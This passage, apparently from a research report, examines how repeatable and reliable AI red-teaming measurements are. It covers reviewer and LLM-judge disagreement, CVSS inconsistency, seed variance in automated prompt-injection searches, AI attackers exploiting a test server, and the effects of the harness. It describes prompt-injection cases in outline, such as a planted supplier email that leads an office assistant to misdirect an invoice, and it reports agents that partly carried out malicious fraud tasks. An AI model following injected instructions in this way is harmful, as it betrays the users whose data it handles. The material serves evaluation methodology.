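Seah and colleagues provide some evidence of how people disagree when judging agents. Their annotators read the task, the agent's reasoning, every tool call and the final answer, but sometimes disagreed about whether a run was harmful. They also differed in how readily they marked unclear runs as impossible to assess, and some forced every run into a pass or a fail.

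The report gives no kappa for these annotators, but the Japanese and Australian teams list separate results for what appear to be the same English transcripts. On the prompt-injection tasks, their totals differ by one transcript out of 76. They differ more on a set of 25 ordinary requests that an agent could handle unsafely, for example by sending a file to the wrong one of two people with the same name. The Japanese team passed one agent on seven of these (28%), and the Australian team passed it on three (12%).

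The Australian team says the agent failed mainly because its tools broke down or it stopped midway. Reviewers could easily treat such runs differently, since the agent did nothing harmful but also nothing useful for the user. The disagreement may be larger than these totals show, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Both teams were also checking labels from Singapore's institute, which could have brought their answers closer together.

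For comparison, STAR's reviewers, who judged chat replies, had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, a score that corrects for chance much as kappa does.

### Severity scores in ordinary software

Security teams commonly rate weaknesses in ordinary software with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An evaluator answers eight questions, such as whether someone can attack over a network and how much confidential information is at risk. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. The designers wanted different evaluators to give the same weakness the same score.

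In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 users of CVSS version 3.1, who each rated four real weaknesses. One was a Chrome flaw that a malicious download can exploit. About 70% of evaluators gave the official answer, that the attack comes over the network, and 30% said that it is local, since the downloaded code runs on the victim's own machine. For an Adobe Acrobat flaw triggered by a malformed document, about 60% chose the official answer, local, and 40% chose network.

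Nine months later, 59 of the same people rated the same weaknesses again, and 68% of them gave a different severity rating. If a person was counted when any one of their four ratings changed, and the changes were independent, only about a quarter of the individual ratings would have to change to produce that figure (1 − 0.75^4 = 0.68). Differences in background between evaluators can't explain these changes, because each person was disagreeing with their own earlier ratings.

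Wunder and colleagues built their survey around questions that experienced evaluators said often start arguments, so evaluators would probably agree more about an average weakness. They found that errors had more to do with the questions themselves than with an evaluator's experience or knowledge of the manual, but an earlier study they cite, by Allodi and colleagues, found that experience improves accuracy. Most evaluators (85%) called CVSS inconsistent, though 80% still found it useful.

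In the office assistant example, a single answer can change the severity rating. Suppose Anna and Ben agree that the planted email arrives over the network, takes no special skill or access, and exposes highly confidential information but does no other damage. They disagree about whether the attack needs a user to take part. Anna says no, because the worker never clicks on anything suspicious. Ben says yes, because the worker has to ask for a summary before the assistant reads the email. Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, Anna's answer gives a score of 7.5 (high) and Ben's gives 6.5 (medium).

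Official guidance for a similar case supports Ben. When an attacker plants code in a web page, evaluators should record that the attack requires a user to take part, because someone has to visit the page. But the guidance predates agents like this one. If an assistant read new mail overnight without being asked, the attack would not require the worker to do anything.

Even if testers scored attacks with perfect consistency, they would still need to assess risk separately. FIRST, the organization that maintains CVSS, says the score measures severity and should not be used to measure risk, which also depends on what the owner stands to lose.

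### Mistakes and contested standards

When two reviewers disagree, the company can start by showing both the log. If Ben thought the assistant had sent the draft, he will see from the outbox that it hadn't. His mistake caused the disagreement, and better records or a second look would have resolved it.

If evaluators agree on the facts, the next step is to look for a rule. Wunder and colleagues found that 30% of their evaluators had never read the CVSS documentation, which could explain some of the answers that differed from the official ones. The rule may also be unclear. An evaluator who finds two reasonable answers to a badly worded question may choose differently at different times, and rewriting the question would help more than retraining the evaluator.

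Some reviewers would still disagree after reading a clear log and the rule carefully, because they want different rules. Seah and colleagues ask whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. A reviewer who thinks about privacy may say no, and one who thinks about treatment may say yes. A label chosen by majority vote would mostly reflect which kind of reviewer the company had hired more of.

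The company can settle such a case for its own assistant by adopting a policy. Reviewers who dislike the policy are still making a mistake if they ignore it. No single company's policy applies to a public comparison of several companies' agents, so it is more informative to publish how the reviewers split. STAR added an arbitration step for annotators who disagreed and treated their disagreement as useful information.

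It can be hard to tell in advance whether a rule is unclear or contested. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on pass and fail conditions for borderline tasks before marking starts. If reviewers still can't agree on a condition after discussing it, they probably disagree about the standard itself, and more careful marking won't help.

### How a judge's errors change the success rate

A pipeline replaces the reviewer with a judge, which can miss a successful attack or mark a failed one as a success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successes.

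Let α be the true success rate, as before. Real successes then contribute TPR × α to the measured rate. Real failures, which make up 1 − α of the runs, contribute FPR × (1 − α). So

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* uses this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer. In the paper's example, attacks on both systems succeed half the time and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly, yet the measured success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The counts below produce these figures for two agents with 100 runs each.

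| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes that the judge marks as successes | 38 | 45 |
| Real failures that the judge marks as successes | 8 | 15 |
| Correct decisions by the judge | 80 | 80 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

On agent A the judge mostly misses successes, and on agent B it mostly raises false alarms. A company that read only the last row would buy agent A without good reason. More runs wouldn't fix these errors, because they are systematic.

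Differences like this do occur with chat models. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whom the paper cites, noticed that both of their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harmful behaviour, an error they rarely made with other models. The method of attack can matter too. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to a request, and the model may answer with nonsense, which some judges count as a success.

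False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose an attack succeeds on 0.2% of attempts, about the rate Anthropic gave for single attempts on Claude Opus 5, and the judge correctly flags 90% of successes but also flags 2% of failures. The measured rate would be 2.2%, eleven times the true rate, and over 90% of the reported successes would be false. If the pipeline instead made 100 attempts and counted the case as broken after any reported success, a perfectly secure agent would appear broken 87% of the time (1 − 0.98^100), assuming independent false alarms.

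The formula also works backwards. Solving it for α gives

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For agent B, whose TPR is 0.90 and FPR 0.30, this is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50, the true rate. To use this formula, someone has to estimate both error rates separately for each agent by labelling some runs the judge marked as failures and some it marked as successes. They also need a definition of success to tell which of the judge's decisions were errors.

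### Changing the judge in Garak

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters in Garak, the scanner that sends prepared prompts to a model. The study covers only chat replies. They ran 25 categories of attack against three models, with the temperature at zero, and collected about 23,000 replies. Both Garak's own judges and a language model, Grok-4.1, marked each reply. Most of Garak's judges follow fixed rules, such as searching for phrases that usually appear in refusals, so they can mark a refusal as a successful attack if its wording is unexpected.

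Both sets of judges read the same replies, so any difference came from the judging. They disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, although that threshold is strict and a category just above it would be fairly stable. In six categories they disagreed on more than half of the replies, and in the worst, "Misleading", they disagreed on 97%. If both sets had judged by tossing coins, they would have disagreed on only about half, so they must have been looking for nearly opposite things.

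To find out which judge was right, Erez and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.2, check the replies in the 22 categories. Garak's judges matched GPT-5.2's verdicts 72% of the time, and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time. The paper describes this difference as an improvement in accuracy from its method, but the figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2.

How useful that is depends on GPT-5.2's accuracy. The first author labelled 200 replies by hand, and GPT-5.2 agreed on 93% of them, with a kappa of 0.85. The raw agreement is only slightly higher than Anna and Ben's, but the kappa is far higher because successes were much more common in this sample. GPT-5.2 raised ten false alarms and missed four successes.

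That check makes it unlikely that the whole gap between 72% and 89% is an illusion. But it shows only that GPT-5.2 mostly applied the success criteria as one of their authors understood them. Someone else might judge success differently, particularly in the categories where GPT-5.2 and that author disagreed most, which included attacks that hide a request in a code and attempts to draw a model into controversial topics.

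Replacing every judge with a language model was not the best choice either, because Garak's own rules agreed with GPT-5.2 more often than Grok-4.1 did in four of the 22 categories. A majority vote among three language models reached 88% agreement, slightly below Grok-4.1 alone. In the "Misleading" category, Garak's judge agreed with GPT-5.2 on 2% of replies, so reversing all its answers would have raised agreement to 98%. A faulty rule like that gives the same wrong answers on every scan, so a company that checked only whether its results were repeatable would not notice the errors.

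### An audit of flagged replies

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with people on a larger scale. The researchers used five methods to attack four open chat models with 100 harmful requests. People scored 6,642 of the replies from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then compared these human labels with the decisions of four existing judges, all language models built or trained to recognize harmful replies.

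On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The widely used HarmBench judge correctly classified about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain harmful requests and about 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Adjusting the threshold for labeling a reply harmful didn't solve the problem.

These results come from replies that are unusually hard to judge. To save labelling time, the researchers first ran a separate judge, StrongREJECT, and had people label only the replies it flagged as harmful. That removed most of the plain refusals, which judges easily classify correctly. In an ordinary test, where most attacks fail and most replies are refusals, the same judges would be right far more often than half the time.

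But a success rate counts the replies that a judge flags, so an audit of those replies is still useful for checking it. By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper's percentages for the two groups are the other way round, but the counts fit its remark that low scores were more common than high ones. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms.

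A judge's precision is the share of the replies it flags that really are harmful. The researchers multiplied each attack's measured success rate by the judge's precision to remove false alarms. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N tries thousands of small variations of a request, so the judge has thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. The correction doesn't restore the successes that the judge missed, so the corrected rate equals the true success rate multiplied by the share of harmful replies that the judge flags.

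Using several judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. High agreement between judges, including a high kappa, can mean that they share a bias.

The human labellers were instructed to count a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its malicious code wouldn't run. Reviewers who cared only about usable instructions would have labelled some of these replies harmless, which would have changed the judges' error rates. The researchers checked 90 of the outside labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions, so people could at least apply this standard consistently.

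### Model judges on agent transcripts

The closest evidence for agents comes from Seah and colleagues' exercise, in which two language models judged the same transcripts as the human annotators. One model's judgments differed from the annotators' on 15% to 36% of the transcripts and the other's on 23% to 41%, depending on the language of the tasks.

Some of the disagreement came from hard cases like the unsent draft. Agents sometimes began a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question. People marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. In other cases the judges were plainly wrong. They mistook a request to move money out of stolen accounts for a harmless one, and one judge classified a run as an outright refusal even though it had written that the agent started the task.

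The exercise's organizers caused some of these errors. They prompted each judge to work out whether the user was malicious, although they already knew the answer for every task. The French team wrote a version of the prompt without that question. For the office assistant, the pipeline could also tell the judge which email was planted and what it asked for, leaving the judge to decide only what the assistant did.

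Judging mistakes were more common for one agent than for the other. For the Kiswahili fraud tasks, one judge disagreed with people on 22% of one agent's transcripts and 53% of the other's. The Kenyan team thought the second agent was harder to judge because it often gave incomplete or ambiguous answers. The Japanese team's results for the English tasks show how such errors can change a comparison.

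| English tasks | Agent | Passed by people | Passed by a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections (38 tasks) | First | 66% | 26% |
| | Second | 8% | 13% |
| Ordinary but risky requests (25 tasks) | First | 68% | 68% |
| | Second | 28% | 72% |

The human graders found that the first agent handled prompt injections far better than the second. The judge ranked the agents in the same order but with a much smaller gap, and on ordinary requests it reversed the human ranking. The samples are small and come from a single run, but the human and judge scores for the second agent differ by 11 tasks out of 25, which is too much to ignore.

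The human labels are not a perfect standard either. The Japanese and Australian teams disagreed with each other most about this agent on these ordinary requests, though both passed it far less often than the judge did. When a judge and a person disagree, the judge is wrong only if the person is right, and one human label per transcript is not enough to tell how often the person was right.

### When a check of the system's state is better

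A pipeline with a fixed judge removes one cause of variation. If Anna's and Ben's pipelines use the same judge with the same instructions, they will classify the unsent draft the same way, as a success or a failure. A judge that follows fixed rules will also give the same result each time it processes the same transcript. But it will repeat its errors too, so its scores can be consistently wrong.

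For some attacks, a pipeline can check the state of the system after the run, as AgentDojo does, instead of interpreting the transcript. For example, it can compare a supplier's bank details before and after the run, or check whether a file still exists. The verdict then doesn't depend on how the assistant worded any warning.

This kind of check works well if the harm leaves a trace that the pipeline can read, someone can describe the harmful result before the test, and the description covers the different ways the assistant could cause it. For example, a check that looks for an attached invoice will miss every run in which the assistant copies the invoice's contents into the body of the message. The formula for judge error also applies to such checks, but their errors are usually easier to find because an engineer can read the rule and try it on runs with known outcomes.

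A state check is much less useful when the harm depends on what a text means or whether someone had permission. It can show that the assistant sent a patient's record to a doctor, but not that the doctor was entitled to it. It also can't rate severity until someone decides what each kind of document is worth.

When an attack leaves a system unchanged, the agent may have resisted it, or the agent's tools or environment may have failed. In the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, agents had to find a hidden string of text, which a program could check exactly. One task's instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. In one of the two sets of puzzles, keyword searches found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one agent's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

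An agent can also try to do harm and fail. In the Farsi tasks, the agents often began harmful activities but only partly completed them, because they struggled to use the tools. The Canadian team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A check of the final state would have counted many of those incomplete attempts as safe. The measured success rate could then have jumped after an upgrade that made the agent no more willing to obey an attacker.

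A pipeline can reduce this problem by recording attempts separately from results. For the office assistant, it could report how often the assistant called the mail tool with an invoice and an outside address, and how often an invoice actually left the company. The misdirected invoice would appear in both counts. If saving a draft uses a different tool, the unsent draft would appear in neither, so the company would still have to decide whether to count drafts.

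## How repeatable automated attack searches are

Once a company has written a brief and chosen a judge, its pipeline can reuse both unchanged every week. Two runs can still give different results, and how much they differ depends largely on whether the attacks come from a stored suite, an adaptive search or an AI agent acting as the tester.

### Replaying a stored suite

Suppose a suite holds Anna's supplier email and 199 others like it. If the company passes Monday's saved transcripts through the judge again, it checks the judge but learns nothing new about the office assistant. If it sends the same 200 emails again on Tuesday, the assistant may respond differently. To find out how much Monday's result depended on the wording of those emails, the company would need 200 new ones, which a stored suite can't supply.

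If each email has a 22% chance of working, the success rate will usually fall between 16% and 28%. About 44 emails will work each day, but only about ten will work on both days. The real overlap would probably be larger, because some emails work far more often than others. Even so, the company could get nearly the same rate on both days but give its engineers two rather different lists of emails to investigate.

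The way people build a suite can also distort its first replay. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) presents a benchmark of crowdsourced attacks on agents. Anyone collecting attacks this way will be tempted to keep the ones that worked. Suppose 1,000 candidate emails include 100 that work half the time and 900 that work 2% of the time. If the company sends each email once, about 68 will work. If it sends those 68 again, only about 25 will work. The success rate falls from 100% to 37% even though the assistant hasn't changed, so the company should ignore the first result and measure the rate on fresh runs.

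Stored attacks also become less useful over time. A vendor that knows the 200 emails can train its model to resist them, and the success rate will then fall even if the assistant gets no better at resisting other attacks. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, argues that static benchmarks create a false sense of security because their attacks don't adapt. He also reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks carry over from one model to another. A suite collected against one model may therefore make the next model look safer than it is, because nobody wrote the attacks for that model. In CAISI's tests on AgentDojo, new attacks succeeded far more often than the strongest old one.

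An old suite is still useful for checking an update. If the company sends the same emails to the old and new versions of the assistant, differences between the attacks can't explain a change in the attack success rate. But a lower rate shows only that the new version handles those emails better.

### One search with five seeds

An adaptive search makes many random choices, such as which earlier attack to build on and how to change it. Software normally makes these choices using a random number generator, a formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. A different seed gives a different sequence, so the search may try different attacks.

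*Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for an agent. The researchers adapted Go-Explore, a method first used on games. The program keeps an archive of situations it has reached with the agent. It picks one, giving priority to those it has visited less often, restores it from a saved copy and tries changed versions of the inputs that led there. If the result counts as new, the program adds it to the archive and can later continue from it.

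The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and could use files, email, web pages and a command line. Some files contained planted instructions. Bhatt and colleagues compared two rules for deciding whether a situation was new. One was based only on the names of the tools the agent had used, while the other also included the details of each tool call, its output and the recent messages. Each search lasted 90 seconds.

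They call every run that set off their detector a finding, but "alert" is a better word because they estimate that 70% to 90% of these runs were false positives.

| Seed | Alerts, tool names only | Alerts, full details |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 1.8 | 4.6 |

A team that used only seed 42 would conclude that the detailed rule is eight times as good, while one that used only seed 1337 would prefer the simple rule. Without seed 42, both rules average exactly 1.75 alerts, so that seed accounts for the whole difference between the means.

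The paper reports an "8×" spread between seeds, but that figure is the ratio of the two rules' results, 16 and 2, at the same seed. It also reports that a single seed can give up to eight times the five-seed mean, but the highest count, 16, is only about 3.5 times the mean of 4.6. The raw counts are easier to interpret. With the detailed rule, the five seeds gave between 0 and 16 alerts.

Bhatt and colleagues suggest that averages settled after three or four seeds, but warn that they looked at only one order of seeds. If seed 42 had come last, the running average for the detailed rule would have been 0, 0.5, 1.7 and 1.75, which looks settled, before jumping to 4.6. When an occasional search finds far more than the rest, a few similar results in a row don't show that the average is reliable.

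More alerts do not necessarily mean more weaknesses. The paper counts an attack as verified only if planted text is followed immediately by a dangerous action that succeeds. One search it reports, using the detailed rule and seed 42, produced 16 alerts but no verified attacks.

The time budget is another source of variation. With seed 42, general searches of 20, 60 and 150 seconds produced 0, 0 and 1 alerts, and Bhatt and colleagues concluded that extra time helps little. But they ran each length only once, and the results with other seeds show that a single run can easily mislead. The same 90 seconds may also allow fewer attempts when the model's provider is busy and responds slowly, so a limit on the number of attempts would probably be easier to reproduce.

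Without a filter to block suspicious prompts, about 20 searches were enough to find four types of attack. No further types appeared in 100 searches, but the number of verified attacks kept growing and reached 54. A company that wants to know which types work may therefore need fewer searches than one that wants to count every successful attack, provided it accepts the researchers' way of dividing attacks into types.

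### What a fixed seed reproduces

If a pipeline uses the same seed and nothing else changes, it will make the same choices in the same order. This helps engineers reproduce a failure so they can fix it, and it lets another team check that a reported result came from the software.

With a hosted agent, though, something usually changes between runs even when the seed is fixed. Bhatt and colleagues ran three 60-second searches with the same seed and got 7, 0 and 0 alerts, probably because the agent's model was sampling its replies at a temperature of 0.7. Once one reply differs, the search has a different archive, and the same random number picks a different entry from it.

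A company could remove this variation by hosting the agent's model itself, using deterministic arithmetic and saving the whole environment, so that each seed always gave the same result. Suppose two companies did this with the detailed rule, one using seed 42 and the other seed 123, and each got the count in the table. The first would report 16 alerts every week and the second would report none. Both tests would be repeatable, but neither company could tell from its own reports that the other result was possible.

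Fixing the seed reproduces one path through the search but does not show whether that path is typical. It can also make a weak comparison look solid. Bhatt and colleagues report that extra rewards for promising behaviour cut the number of alerts by 94%, from 16 to 1, but they ran this comparison only with seed 42. The other four seeds gave 0, 1, 4 and 2 alerts without the rewards, so a result of 1 would not have been unusual. They acknowledge that their single-seed results are uncertain.

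A table in the same paper rates Go-Explore as reproducible and manual red-teaming as not reproducible. Bhatt and colleagues didn't test any people, so the figures given for manual work are typical ones from the security literature. Their own counts support the rating for Go-Explore only if "reproducible" means that someone can run the program again.

To learn what its search usually finds, a company should choose several seeds before seeing any results, run them all and report every count. It should also check for searches that failed to explore. The paper labels both zeros for seed 123 "no exploration", so they reflect the search much more than the agent's security.

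### Four hundred attacks on one server

An AI agent acting as the tester has even more freedom than a search program. The variation in its results is easier to measure against a target that barely varies. Galip Erdem, an independent researcher, used a deliberately vulnerable server as the target in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*. The server was ordinary software, not an AI agent, so most of the variation came from the testers and the services that ran them.

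The server had three weaknesses: a web shop whose database accepted commands from visitors, a remote login with a weak password, and a file service that anyone could access. Four language models each attacked the server 100 times. The harness prompted the model for a command, ran it and returned the output, up to 25 times per run. It also prompted the model to move on if the model stayed too long in one phase of the attack.

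| Model | Runs that exploited all three weaknesses | Distinct strategies | Most common reason for falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 | Stopped within three steps (8 runs) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 | Service errors (39 runs) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 | Reached the step limit (23 runs) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 69 | Declared the work finished too early (52 runs) |

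A strategy here is the sequence of phases in a run, such as scanning the server, attacking the shop and then trying the login. GPT-4o-mini's 98 strategies are therefore 98 routes to the same three weaknesses. Its runs were also the longest, so they had more chances to diverge. Even its 56 fully successful runs, which found all three weaknesses, each followed a different sequence. A company that compared only the lists of weaknesses from those runs would miss these differences, which appear in the logs.

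The step limit affected the ranking too. GPT-4o-mini used all its steps in 72 runs, and in 23 of those runs it still had a weakness left to exploit. A higher limit might have raised its score of 56.

### Differences that came from the set-up

The four models ran under different conditions, which limits how well the table compares them. Erdem meant to run them all at a temperature of 0.3, but the program left the setting out of its requests to Anthropic, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0. The three hosted models received only about the last five exchanges of their own work, while Qwen, which ran locally, received its full history. One attack tool also kept saved results between runs, so all but two of the 400 runs began with part of a scan already done. Erdem estimates that this saved 5 to 30 seconds per run without changing the number of steps.

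The service errors were more serious. Anthropic's service was overloaded during the test and cut short 39 of Claude's runs. The harness recorded each error as a refusal, and an early draft of the paper claimed that Claude had refused in 42% of runs. When Erdem read the logs, he found no refusals.

All 61 of Claude's uninterrupted runs exploited all three weaknesses. Its score therefore reflects Anthropic's capacity that night at least as much as the model's ability, and without the errors Claude might well have finished ahead of Gemini. Erdem argues that the outage widens the uncertainty without biasing the estimates, but the published rates count the interrupted runs as failures, which lowers them.

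The service errors also became more common as the night went on. Claude broke into the shop's database in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50. If someone had repaired the server halfway through, the repair would have seemed to work even if it had done nothing. A pipeline should record service errors separately from failed attacks and repeat the runs that the errors interrupted.

The effect of memory is harder to assess. Qwen found a password on the file service and tried it on the remote login in 57% of its runs, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49%, but Claude and Gemini never did. According to the paper's method section, GPT-4o-mini had the same short history as Claude and Gemini, so Qwen's longer history doesn't seem to explain the difference, although the abstract suggests it does. The order of attack may matter more. Qwen and GPT-4o-mini usually went to the file service first, so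 they could find the password before trying the login, while Claude and Gemini began with the shop.

With 100 runs, the 95% interval around a rate near 50% is about ten percentage points either way. It narrows to about four points when the true rate is near 5% or 95%. With only ten runs, the interval around a rate near 50% would be about 26 points either way. A survey that Erdem cites found that earlier studies typically reported between one and ten runs per model. These intervals account only for chance, not for faults such as a wrong temperature setting or an overloaded service. More runs with the same fault would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

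### AI testers that follow a written procedure

AI testers can be very consistent when the task leaves them little to decide. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave three AI models a written specification for testing the security of medical prediction models, which predict outcomes such as death in intensive care and are not AI agents. Each auditor had 40 turns to program four set attacks from step-by-step descriptions, combine the results with a given formula and write a report.

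Each model attempted six versions of the task three times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each earned the full score of 1.0 in all 18 runs. GPT-4o earned it in 11. In the other seven, it stopped before writing the report, made an arithmetic mistake while combining the results, or submitted an empty file.

The same specification therefore gave consistent results with two models and inconsistent results with a third. Even eighteen perfect runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%, and the three runs on a single version are compatible with a rate above 60%. Eniolade calls the study a pilot for this reason.

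The auditors also had an easier task than Erdem's testers. Each audit had a reference answer, and the specification listed the attacks to use, so two competent auditors had little reason to differ. But none of them was looking for weaknesses outside those four attacks. An equally strict procedure for the office assistant would probably make reports more consistent too, but its testers wouldn't be looking for weaknesses outside the listed attacks either.

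Better models may also make open-ended tests more repeatable. The four models in Erdem's study were small or fairly old by 2026, while the two newer OpenAI models in UK AISI's simulated network attack succeeded in every run that finished. But this shows only that the task was within those two models' ability, and they could still succeed on some runs and fail on others against a harder target.

### The software around the attacker

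An AI tester has its own harness, separate from that of the agent it attacks. In August 2026, Lasso Security published an experiment on the tester's harness, which TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model in AI security* (2026) describes in detail. Lasso ran five attacker models under both deepagents, an open-source framework, and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. The targets were five simulated applications in fields such as finance and healthcare. Each of the ten combinations of model and harness attempted 20 missions five times, for 1,000 runs in total.

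The two harnesses did almost equally well on average across all the models, but Kimi K2.6 succeeded 22 times under deepagents and once under the SDK. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) gives the rates as roughly 24% and 1%, perhaps because some runs weren't counted. Whether measured by counts or rates, the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

The cause was a translation layer, which the other models needed because the SDK expects Anthropic's message format. Kimi's attacks lasted 14.3 turns on average under deepagents but only one turn through the translation layer. A company that ran only the SDK version would have mistaken these one-turn attacks for evidence that its applications resisted Kimi well.

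According to Underhill, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar overall success under both harnesses, but did much better at extracting hidden instructions under one and at producing harmful content under the other. Claude Sonnet 5 did about equally well under both. On the same four missions, a content filter on each harness's requests to the attacker's own model blocked around 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks under deepagents and none under the SDK, because the two harnesses formatted the requests differently.

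Lasso also looked at how each harness builds its prompt. Deepagents adds about 7,000 characters of its own instructions after the user's, while the SDK puts most of its instructions in the descriptions of the tools. According to TechTalks, this redirected the attacks, because models attend less reliably to text in the middle of a long prompt. That is plausible, but the harnesses differ in many other ways, and the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the instructions' position. Lasso also limited the attackers to one tool, so the results may not hold for testers that can plan with many.

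Other studies also suggest that the harness affects results. *How good is your harness?* separates the effects of the harness and the model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of computer tasks, and finds that choosing the best harness improves scores about as much as choosing the best model. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two configurations of one coding harness, using the same model and tasks. The control passes the full conversation to the model, while the other shortens old tool results and steps in when work stalls. The change in configuration affected how often the agent succeeded. Erdem's harness also trimmed old messages and stepped in when a run stalled, so similar details could have affected his results.

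Small gaps between AI testers are hard to interpret. In ProjectDiscovery's *Watching Agents Work*, a group of open models reached 52 of 54 security targets and a group of closed models reached 48. The post draws no conclusion from this difference, because changing the harness alone moved the result by more than four targets.

### When the attacker model changes

A company can save its harness but often can't save the model that writes the attacks. If the provider updates that model, its attacks may get better, or it may start refusing to write them. Either change would alter the success rate against the office assistant, even if the assistant had stayed the same. Recording the model's exact version, as Erdem did, at least lets a later reader see that tests before and after the update used different attackers.

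Running an open model locally solves this problem, because the company can keep a copy of it indefinitely. But a frozen attacker becomes outdated, much like a stored suite, because real attackers will move on to stronger models. The company could rerun the old attacker to see whether the assistant has changed since last year, and also run a current one to get a better idea of the present danger.

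### How many runs a claim needs

The right number of runs depends on the claim, and also on what counts as a run. A thousand attempts within one adaptive search are not a thousand independent tests, since they all grew from the same early choices. Suppose the success rate varies between searches with variance σ_s², and individual attempts within a search vary with variance σ_a². If the company runs m searches of n attempts each, the variance of its average success rate is roughly

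σ_s² / m + σ_a² / (m × n).

More attempts per search reduce only the last term. If the average rate is 20% and searches typically differ from it by 10 percentage points, one search of 1,000 attempts gives an estimate with a standard error of about 10 points. Ten searches of 100 attempts cost about the same and reduce the standard error to about 3.4 points. But the company can't keep shortening its searches, because a search of 100 attempts will never find an attack that takes 500 attempts to develop.

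The following numbers assume 95% confidence and independent repetitions. For the two comparisons, they give the company an 80% chance of detecting the change.

| Claim | Repetitions needed |
|---|---|
| This attack has worked | One success with a good log |
| This attack works less than 5% of the time | 59 attempts, all failures |
| This attack works less than 1% of the time | 299 attempts, all failures |
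| This attack works about half the time, within 10 points | About 100 attempts |
| This attack works about half the time, within 5 points | About 400 attempts |
| An update cut the success rate from 50% to 20% | About 40 attempts on each version |
| An update cut the success rate from 20% to 10% | About 200 attempts on each version |
| The average number of alerts per search, within 2 | About 40 whole searches, if they vary as much as Bhatt and colleagues' detailed searches did |

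The last figure is very rough because it relies on a spread estimated from only five searches. A company in that position could start with ten searches, check how much their results differ, and then decide how many more to run.

None of these numbers carries over to a new version of the assistant. If the vendor replaces its model after 400 attempts, the company has a good estimate only for the old version. The company can resend the stored attacks within hours, but it has to run the search again to find out whether the new version has new weaknesses.

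## Whether automated tests find what human testers find

Suppose the company runs its pipeline against the office assistant every Monday for a month and gets almost the same list of weaknesses each time. Anna and Ben never agreed that closely, so the company may think of replacing them. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. A pipeline tries far more attacks than a person can.
2. It treats every attack the same way and never gets tired.
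3. Its results are therefore more consistent than those of human testers.
4. They are therefore better evidence of how secure the agent is.

Srivastava and colleagues state the first two steps in general terms, describing automated testing as continuous, large in scale and free of the constraints of human work. The third step is true of only some pipelines, because an adaptive search can give very different results from one run to the next. The fourth step doesn't follow even if the first three are true.

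### Missing the same weaknesses every week

Suppose the assistant has 20 weaknesses and the pipeline finds the same eight every Monday. Anna and Ben also find eight each, but only three appear on both their lists.

| | Two runs of the pipeline | Anna and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses each one finds | 8 | 8 |
| Weaknesses in common | 8 | 3 |
| Different weaknesses in total | 8 | 13 |
| Capture–recapture estimate of all weaknesses | 8 | about 21 |

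The pipeline's two runs find exactly the same weaknesses, but the company learns less from them than from the two people. The estimate is also badly wrong, because it implies that no weaknesses remain when 12 do. Capture–recapture assumes that the two searches are independent, and two runs of one pipeline aren't. If nobody wrote a goal about changing a supplier's bank details, both runs will miss that weakness.

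Consistency does help a company that wants to check an update, but only for the eight weaknesses that the pipeline finds.

A defender of automation could argue that a pipeline tries so many attacks that it is unlikely to miss much. A few studies have compared human testers with automated ones closely enough to test parts of this claim.

### More attempts and more successes

Dreadnode, a security firm, runs Crucible, a free site where people try to break language models set up as puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the user has to extract a secret from a chat model. Users can type messages by hand or write a program to send them. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles.

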